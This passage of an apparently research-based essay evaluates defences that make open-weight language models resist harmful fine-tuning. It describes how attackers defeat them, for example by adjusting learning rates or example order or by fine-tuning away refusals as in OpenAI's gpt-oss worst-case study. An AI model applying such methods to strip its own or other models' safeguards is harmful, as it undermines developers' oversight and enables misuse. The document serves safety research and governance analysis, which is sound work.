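| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Representation Noising | 32.5% | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Over 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
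| Filtered pretraining | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Over 510 | 126 |

TAR seems to resist well at the lowest learning rate. After 510 steps its score had risen only from 29.0% to 30.7%, while RMU's had reached 55.8%. At higher rates, TAR lasted only 126 steps at 0.000005 and 66 at 0.00001. The four defences missing from the table lasted between 20 and 73 steps at every rate from 0.000005 upwards.

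GradDiff, which raises the loss on hazardous text and keeps it low on other text, seems to do better than TAR at a learning rate of 0.000005. However, it lasted 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. That fits one run that lasted all 510 steps and two that ended after about 80, so an attacker who tried three times would probably have succeeded twice.

Attackers can also choose the learning rate, so the smallest number of steps in each row matters most. On Llama, it is 66 for TAR, 50 for GradDiff and between 20 and 43 for the other seven defences. The unprotected model needed 10 steps, so the fastest attack on TAR took about 6.6 times as many. Some of that delay comes from TAR's lower starting score, which left 31 points to gain, compared with 12 for the unprotected model.

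The filtered model lasted longest, but it isn't a Llama model and was pretrained on far less text. Rosati and colleagues note that even its unfiltered counterpart hardly learns at learning rates below 0.00001, so some of its slowness may come from the base model rather than the filter. The comparison doesn't include the unfiltered counterpart, so it can't separate the two effects.

Rosati and colleagues were comparing older defences with their own, so this evaluation isn't independent. Their earlier method, Representation Noising, did no better than most, so they don't seem to have favoured it. The list also includes methods such as RMU that are mainly designed to remove knowledge and have no separate step to keep it from coming back.

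### Why both tests need the same learning rates

Suppose a defence only divides every gradient by ten. With plain gradient descent, training the protected model at a learning rate of 0.00001 is then the same as training the unprotected one at 0.000001. A developer who tested harmful training at 0.000001 might see almost no change and report strong resistance. If the developer then tested harmless training at 0.00003, the model would learn, and they could report trainability too. Both results would be correct, but the defence would treat harmful and harmless data the same way, and anyone could defeat it by raising the learning rate.

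The published evidence for TAR does not rule out a milder version of this mistake. Its designers trained the protected models on economics at a learning rate of 0.000002. In the comparison above, TAR resisted at 0.000001 but not at 0.000005. Nobody has reported how quickly the model learns economics at 0.00001, where it relearned the biology in 66 steps, or whether it learns any economics at 0.000001. If it learns none, its resistance at that rate is just a general failure to learn.

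Representation Noising has slightly better evidence, because Rosati and colleagues tested harmless and harmful training at the same learning rate, 0.00008. The protected Llama-2 learned to write restaurant records at that rate, but its harmfulness score was only 0.12 after training on 10,000 harmful examples, compared with 0.73 for the unprotected model. On those figures, the defence resisted harmful training while still allowing harmless training, at least for tasks as different as restaurant records and questions about crime.

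The harmful and harmless tests should search the same range of learning rates, with as many attempts for the customer as for the attacker. The rate chosen can differ between the tests, since a customer and an attacker may each do best at a different one.

### How small changes in a test can reverse its result

The TAR paper reported that the defence withstood 1,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. In the later comparison, it lasted 66 steps at both a lower rate (0.00001) and a higher one (0.00003). The two tests used different versions of Llama and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

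*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested Representation Noising and TAR on the protected models that their designers had published. For Representation Noising, the researchers first kept the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled instead of leaving fixed. They ran this test with five random seeds and found that the randomness alone could make the defence fail. Different seeds could also break TAR.

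Other ordinary differences, such as the training software and the wording around each test question, also changed the results a great deal. None of these changes required a new attack. A defence that works for only one order of the examples offers little protection, because an attacker can try again with a different order.

Qi and colleagues also question what the tests measure. Methods meant to remove knowledge often leave it easy to recover, so a low WMDP score doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. A customer could therefore download a model that scores at chance on WMDP and restore some of the blocked knowledge without noticing.

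They suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would name the kinds of training, the range of learning rates and the number of steps that the testers tried.

Both defences date from 2024, and Qi and colleagues accept that later versions might work better. They also say that such defences may already make attacks harder in some cases. The study is good evidence against trusting a single favourable test, but it doesn't show how well newer methods work.

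### What TamperBench found about resistance

More recently, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with TamperBench, the common set of tests that searches many training options for each model. For every model, they found at least one method that raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' designers had published.

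TAR helped a little, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected Llama. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

They also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. CTRL damaged the Llama models' abilities about as badly as T-Vaccine did, but harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70 with either defence. So a defence can badly damage a model's abilities without making it resistant.

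The results were better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for this attack, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, no version of either defence they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82.

A dataset with 2% harmful examples is closer to what a careless company might use than to what a determined attacker would choose. Selective defences may therefore be more useful against accidents than against misuse, but only if the company can still train the model for its own task.

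### How much of the filtered model's lead comes from the filter?

Filtered pretraining did best in the comparison across learning rates, and *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance for thousands of fine-tuning steps. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the missing knowledge explains these results.

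They start from the fact that the information in a model's weights doesn't determine how fast it learns. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0 and has to reach either 1 or −1, and its loss is half the squared error. The starting weight contains no information about which answer is right, but at a learning rate of 1 the model reaches either one in a single step. So proving that a released model contains no information about a dangerous subject doesn't prove that the model would be slow to learn it.

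The speed also depends on which weights a developer uses to represent the model. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, as in SpecDef, but some are much easier to train than others. Rosati and colleagues took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, made alternative versions that gave the same answers, and trained each for 293 steps on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows average scores over three runs, on the training questions and on questions the model hadn't seen.

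| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, alternative version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, alternative version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. However, its alternative version caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions. An alternative version of the unfiltered model also learned more slowly than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account.

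That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has trained on, the faster filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model by 6 points, down from 14.7. With three runs, the remaining difference could be chance or a real effect of the filter. A fairer test would compare the fastest version of each model, since the unfiltered model might speed up too. Training for 293 steps on exam questions is also a different task from the 10,000 steps on scientific papers in *Deep Ignorance*.

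The experiment shows that a number of steps applies only to the version of the model it was measured on. Filtering still has the best results of the selective methods, but nobody yet knows how large its advantage is.

### Does harmless training wear a defence away?

A selective defence lets people train the model on harmless data, so it must still work after they do. Rosati and colleagues tested this by training a model defended with Representation Noising on each of the five GEM datasets, then fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00003. After the harmful fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 0.08 with no prior harmless training, 0.08 or lower with prior training on four of the datasets, and 0.27 with prior training on CACAPO, the news dataset.

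The protected model was still much safer than the unprotected one, which scored 0.67 after the same two rounds of training. The unprotected model scored 0.47 without the harmless round, so harmless training had made it easier to corrupt too. But the CACAPO result came from one run at a fairly low learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues don't establish why that dataset weakened the defence, so a developer couldn't have told customers in advance to avoid it.

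Circuit breaking and an early version of TAR had the same weakness. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning left the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average harmfulness score of 0.35. CRL, a defence that builds on circuit breaking, lowered this to 0.26 but did not change the average score under malicious attacks.

This erosion weakens the argument that trainability reduces the number of unlocked copies. In the invented example with 10,000 honest users, a total block led to an average of 5 unlocked copies and a selective defence to only 0.25, because it satisfied 9,500 of the users. Suppose that all 9,500 train the model and 10% of them upload the result, giving 950 uploaded models. If harmless training destroys the protection in 0.5% of these, it adds 4.75 unlocked copies and brings the total back to 5. The people who upload them would not have tried to remove the defence and wouldn't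 know that it was gone.

Developers can reduce the problem by simulating both attacks and harmless training, as TAR does. Data filtering should be less affected, because ordinary text can't restore facts it doesn't contain. Still, testing resistance only on a freshly downloaded model is not enough if people will train the model and pass it on.

### Harmful lessons inside harmless-looking examples

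Most tests treat each training example as either harmful or harmless, but An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, studied datasets with harmful material inside otherwise useful examples. Two programs that screen training data blocked far fewer of these examples than openly harmful ones, and existing defences failed to keep the trained models safe.

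Attackers who run the weights on their own machines don't need to get their data past a screening program. For open models, hidden harmful data is a greater danger to honest users, who often train on data that somebody else collected. A company might check a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that answers harmful requests. Hidden data would also make it harder for a selective defence to block only the harmful examples.

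An and colleagues propose a remedy that works on each token instead of each example. It compares the probabilities that two other models give to the token, one of them safe and the other with its safeguards removed. If the unsafe model finds the token much more likely, the method reduces what the model learns from it. With the settings they recommend, the share of the gradient that remains is approximately

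$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2\,p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)$$

If both models give a token a probability of 50%, all of the gradient remains. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe model gives it 50%, only 4% of the gradient remains. The model can therefore still learn from a useful example even if part of it is harmful.

But this method runs during fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control. Honest users could adopt it to protect themselves, but attackers would leave it out. The method can make fine distinctions between harmful and harmless training when the trainer cooperates, but building those distinctions into weights that anyone can change is much harder.

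### What if the attacker doesn't need training?

Some tampering needs no training at all, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against it.

This reduces the value of every defence discussed so far, but especially of one that blocks all training. Such a defence stops honest users from training the model for any purpose, while people who only want to remove its refusals can use another route. A selective defence leaves the same routes open but restricts honest users less. Blocking all training makes more sense against misuse that requires the model to learn something new, such as the details of a subject that the developer left out of pretraining. Even then, a developer should first check how much harm people could do with the model as released.

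### Is there really a trade-off?

The selective defences that other teams have tested are weak. They often delay harmful fine-tuning by only tens or hundreds of steps, and ordinary changes to the learning rate or random seed can remove much of that delay. These results don't show that a strong selective defence is impossible, or that these defences are weak because they leave the model trainable. CTRL and T-Vaccine failed even though they badly damaged the Llama models, and the proof that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef with modest effort applies to a wide class of methods that slow training, including those that slow all training.

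Some newer results are more encouraging and show that a defence can, to some extent, both resist harmful fine-tuning and keep a model trainable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests PATCHER, the defence that repeatedly reuses one long simulated attack. A small model protected with PATCHER was fine-tuned on three harmful datasets and tested with three collections of harmful requests. It had the lowest success rate for harmful requests in all nine combinations. After full fine-tuning, it had also learned mathematics about as well as a model with ordinary safety training.

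However, attacks on PATCHER succeeded between 15.7% and 71.4% of the time, depending on the data. In the worst case, the rate for the model with ordinary safety training was only slightly higher, at 76.1%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every combination, which is another reason to wait for outside tests before trusting PATCHER's figures. PATCHER's poor mathematics scores with LoRA may also be an early sign of a trade-off.

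To find out whether there is one, researchers would have to measure resistance and trainability together, for many defences, on the same base model and under one set of rules. Two ratios would be enough for a first comparison:

$$S_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{t^{*}_{\text{harmful}}}{t_{\text{harmful}}}, \qquad S_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{t^{*}_{\text{harmless}}}{t_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Each t is the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score at the best learning rate for that task, and the asterisk marks the protected model. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, TAR's harmful slowdown was about 6.6. The harmless slowdown is unknown for TAR and every other defence in that comparison.

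Besides TamperBench, researchers could build on *TamperTest* (2026), which tracks a model's safety and general capabilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. Neither reports how quickly a protected model learns a harmless task. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning results before release.

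A plot could compare how much each defence slows harmful training with how much it slows harmless training. A defence that slowed both equally would lie on the diagonal, and a selective one would lie on the side where harmful training slows more. Testing each defence at several strengths would give a curve instead of a single point. If harmless training slowed along every curve as resistance rose, that would be good evidence of a trade-off in current methods, and developers could use the curves to see how much trainability they would lose for each gain in resistance.

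## What of research that needs the blocked training itself?

To draw those curves, researchers would have to fine-tune every protected model on harmful data, which is the training that the defences aim to prevent. Some people who study dangerous models or protect others from them also have good reasons to do this training. A selective defence that worked perfectly would hinder them, though it would still let a company train a model to sort insurance claims.

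### Who else trains on harmful data?

To filter out threats, a website's moderators may train a classifier on thousands of examples. A defence that blocks this training is only a nuisance, because a small, older model without the defence can usually sort messages well enough.

Some safety researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, for example by inserting flaws into software whenever a certain phrase appears. They check whether existing tests detect the problem and whether further training removes it. An older model is good enough for much of this work, but findings about a weak model may not hold for a much stronger one.

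Biodefence research has fewer substitutes for the blocked training. A group that develops vaccines may want a model trained on how dangerous viruses spread, and an attacker would want one too. If only the most capable open-weight models are good enough for the group's work, it needs to give the same model the same training as an attacker would.

Testing a defence requires the protected model, but not necessarily anyone's permission. Anyone can download the model and try to fine-tune it on harmful data, and a failed attempt is a useful result. Qi and colleagues retested Representation Noising and TAR this way on published models.

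Measuring how much a defence slows harmful training requires the unprotected version of the same model. For a defence built on Llama, testers can get that version from Meta. If a developer released a new model only in protected form, outsiders could not measure the slowdown or check a claim that the model was still trainable. The developer could demonstrate the defence on an older model whose unprotected weights are already public, but the result might not carry over to the new one.

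Harmful data are also hard to share. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that datasets collected to build defences could help attackers, and suggests keeping them private or using harmless subjects as stand-ins. Other groups can't repeat an experiment if the data are private, and tests on a harmless subject don't show whether the defence works on a harmful one.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

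Developers have often estimated the danger of an open-weight release by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers fine-tuned the larger of its two models to make it as capable as they could in two high-risk fields, biology and cybersecurity.

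The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, though too small to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in each field and let it use tools such as a web browser.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged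 that o3 fell short of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model improved on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This strengthens their conclusion that it might add only a little. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

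Another laboratory could fill the first gap by fine-tuning the other models, because they are all trainable. If every developer blocked training, this would no longer be possible. OpenAI would have unprotected copies of its own models but not of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, and comparing worst cases would mean relying on each company's figures for its own model.

A developer that plans to release a protected model should try harmful fine-tuning on both the protected copy and an unprotected one. The first test shows how well the defence holds, and the second shows how much harm the model could do if someone breaks the defence. A company that published only the first result could make a very dangerous model look safe.

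The study also found that most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and using the browser. This suggests that a defence that only stopped the model from learning new biology would have left most of that improvement available to an attacker.

Wallace and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights private and described their methods only in outline. They also call for methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. A developer that supports such methods can still do this research by testing the model before applying the defence, but outside researchers don't have that option.

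### Why the weights can't tell who is training

When a vaccine researcher and an attacker train the same model on the same data, their gradients are identical, so a defence built into the weights can't block one without blocking the other.

Some research uses different training data from an attacker's. For example, a classifier learns to label threats, while an attacker's model learns to write them, and a selective defence could try to allow the first kind of training and block the second. But someone testing a defence has to copy the attacker as closely as possible, so a defence that allowed the tester's training would also allow the attacker's.

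To treat the two differently, the developer has to add something that only the permitted person has:

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, D, \eta, k)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the data, η for the learning rate and F for the training method. The last term, k, could be a secret file, an approved computer or an account on the developer's servers. Somebody has to decide who gets k and which kinds of training require it.

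### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the framework that introduced the four conditions, the defender decides what counts as harmful. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs agreement about what harm is, and that defining it is "a contentious issue" and might favour some groups at the expense of others.

In practice, a dataset defines what counts as harmful. If a developer's dataset marks every text that contains a slur as toxic, a defence built on it may unintentionally hinder a charity that trains a model on its members' accounts of being abused. Casper and colleagues note that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and that content moderation has its own biases.

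People who disagree with an open-weight model's refusals can usually retrain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count this among the main benefits of open weights. The developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while people who build on an open model can choose differently. A defence against harmful fine-tuning removes some of that choice.

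The definition could also expand. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work might restrict training in fields that are risky but not harmful, such as health, law, finance and military uses. A hospital would then need permission to train a model for its ordinary work. PMP, the method that leaves some of the weights untrained, goes further and treats all fine-tuning without the developer's secret mask as unauthorized, whether or not it is harmful.

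There is much wider agreement about biological weapons than about offensive fiction. Nobody can revise the defence after release, so it makes sense to reserve it for harms that are both severe and uncontroversial. But that wouldn't help the vaccine researcher, whose field such a defence would cover.

### Masks and missing parts

PMP controls permission through a secret mask, the list of weights that approved users train. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of control essential to a model that resists fine-tuning. But the mask restores only part of the lost trainability, so approved researchers would still have a model that learns less well than an ordinary one.

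The developer decides who gets the mask. An independent researcher without a university post, or one known for criticizing the company, might find it hard to qualify. A leak would also be hard to contain. A mask needs only one bit per weight, so the mask for Wang and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter model would fit in about 140 megabytes. The developer couldn't change the mask after release, because it describes weights that everyone already has.

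A developer could also withhold part of the model at release. Tse and colleagues describe recent work that tries to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pretraining. The developer could then leave a module out of the public release and give it only to vetted biologists. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, and if the module leaked, the public would gain the withheld abilities.

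*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests cryptographic methods that make it impossible to change the weights without authorization. A related idea is to publish an encrypted model that computes on encrypted inputs, with the developer controlling the encryption. Casper and colleagues report that current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

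### Unprotected weights for vetted researchers

The simplest arrangement is to give approved researchers the unprotected model. They can then train it on anything, examine its internal signals and compare it with the protected version. The developer usually decides who qualifies, but a public body could instead.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies soon spread over file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

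Suppose each approved group has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, through carelessness, theft or a disaffected employee. The chance of at least one leak is then 9.5% with 20 groups and 63.3% with 200. A developer who wants to prevent leaks will therefore favour a short list, probably of well-known laboratories with good security. Small universities and researchers in poorer countries are likely to be left out, although including them would make the outside scrutiny more independent.

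One leak would do as much damage as an unlocked copy, and nobody would have had to break anything.

Doing this research before the weights are released can reduce the risk. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write. Selected security partners first tested the model in a controlled setting. More people then gained access, including through an API, and Z.AI released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. A similar plan could let outside researchers try harmful fine-tuning while the developer could still change the model or cancel the release. But they would have to finish within the developer's schedule, and the plan wouldn't help researchers whose questions came up later.

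### Training on the developer's machines

A developer could also keep the unprotected weights private and let researchers train them remotely. The researcher would send data and instructions, the developer would run the training, and the researcher would test the result without downloading it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) offers an example to follow from medicine, the OpenSAFELY platform, which lets academics analyse patient records without seeing the raw data.

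The main advantage is that the developer can withdraw access if, for example, someone steals a researcher's password. The thief might have obtained dangerous answers by then, but would not have a model to share.

An ordinary fine-tuning service would not be enough, because it screens out harmful data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using such a service as a step towards open release would normally not want to restrict the data, in order to see realistic misuse. Researchers also need to look inside the model. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, current APIs offer too little depth and flexibility for many kinds of research and evaluation.

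The developer would also see everything the researchers did, including work that might embarrass it, and could turn down a project or stop it halfway. The same report stresses the value of outside evaluation because companies should not judge their own work. A government institute or a university consortium could run the machines instead, which would make the research more independent but add another place where the weights could leak.

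This research also needs funding. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cites conflicting evidence on whether computing power holds academics back. Most respondents to one survey did not consider it their main constraint, but other studies found that unequal access limits academics' contribution to research on leading models. Cost is a clear obstacle to work like OpenAI's, since few universities can spend a million dollars on one estimate. Publicly funded computers would help, but their administrators would need to check that people used them for the stated purpose without prying into confidential work, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

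### Permission enforced by hardware

A company could encrypt a model so that only approved chips holding the key can run or modify it. A biodefence laboratory's machines could have permission to train it, while other people's machines could only run it. The developer, the chip maker or a regulator could decide which machines qualify.

Tse and colleagues find the idea promising but say that nobody has demonstrated it on the largest models. Casper and colleagues expect it to help in niche cases at best, and warn that the need for specialized, secure hardware could exclude developers with less money. That requirement could also exclude researchers who work on second-hand graphics cards. And if one person extracted the decrypted weights from an approved machine, they could publish a copy that needed no permission.

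A third possibility is to split the model, running some layers on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. They see both split and hardware-locked models as possible steps before a full open release.

### What licences and laws allow

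Some current licences place almost no limits on training. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, and both licences let people modify a model and publish the result. Meta's Llama licences are stricter and forbid uses such as weapons development.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A university is more likely to obey them, since its lawyers will read the licence before a project starts. A broadly worded ban could therefore stop a biodefence group without stopping a criminal.

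The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, the Act's code of practice expects developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. The Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate such a model and to request access on their behalf, but it gives other researchers no right to access.

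A person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under a rough test in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a change qualifies if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Harmful fine-tuning normally uses far less. The biothreat papers in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 0.06% as many tokens as the pretraining data. So these duties will seldom apply to someone who strips a model's safeguards, or to a researcher who does the same to study it. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

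A 2023 US executive order asked the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's report, published in July 2024, recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Good-faith researchers also need protection from developers. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws privately first. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer one, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to good-faith safety tests.

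A safe harbour requires few resources and could cover researchers without a famous employer, provided that protection depends on what they do and not just on whether they are on an approved list. It wouldn't make a protected model trainable, but it would let researchers try to break the defence without fearing a lawsuit. They would still have to keep any unlocked copy to themselves. A safe harbour would matter more if legislators made it illegal to remove a training block, because such a law might not exempt research. In 2024, American officials declined to add an exemption for research on generative AI to the law against breaking digital locks.

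### Open research or tighter limits?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that research on how models work, and on their security and safety, often needs the weights, and that a developer's safeguards can make some studies impossible. For example, one group simulating online communities needed a model that would produce toxic speech, because real people do, and most closed models would have suppressed it. Companies also retire closed models, so later researchers can't repeat the experiments.

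They want critics to show marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or other existing tools. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out or only partly covered a step needed to show this. In their analysis, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, partly because users can fine-tune an image model on a particular person. That supports defending against this one kind of training, though they add that people will keep misusing the models already released.

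Their analysis dates from early 2024, and models have become far more capable since. They expected marginal risk to change as capabilities grew, so their method is less outdated than their individual findings.

Others would restrict the most capable models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, look for other ways to achieve the goals of open release. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than in closed ones, because an open release reaches both amateurs and well-funded groups. They would suspend the release of models that crossed certain red lines and allow staged or restricted access to models that did not.

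Wallace and colleagues identify a weakness in relying on marginal risk alone. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each model were 5% more capable than the last, capability would double in about 15 releases. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

Casper and colleagues want methods that make open release safer without giving up its benefits. They expect some models to enable serious misuse if their weights are open, and others to hold back science or concentrate power if their weights are closed. But they see little commercial incentive to build strong safeguards. None of the technical reports for the ten most downloaded model families they reviewed from 2025 mentioned training the model to resist tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats the same conflict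 as a question of how to give outside researchers the access they need while respecting companies' commercial and safety concerns.

These positions differ over which models to release, but all of them depend on evidence from harmful fine-tuning. Advocates of openness need it to show that the marginal risk is low, and advocates of restriction need it to show that a model has crossed a threshold. If a developer blocked training and didn't share the unprotected model, only that developer could produce this evidence about its model, and it would have a commercial interest in the result.
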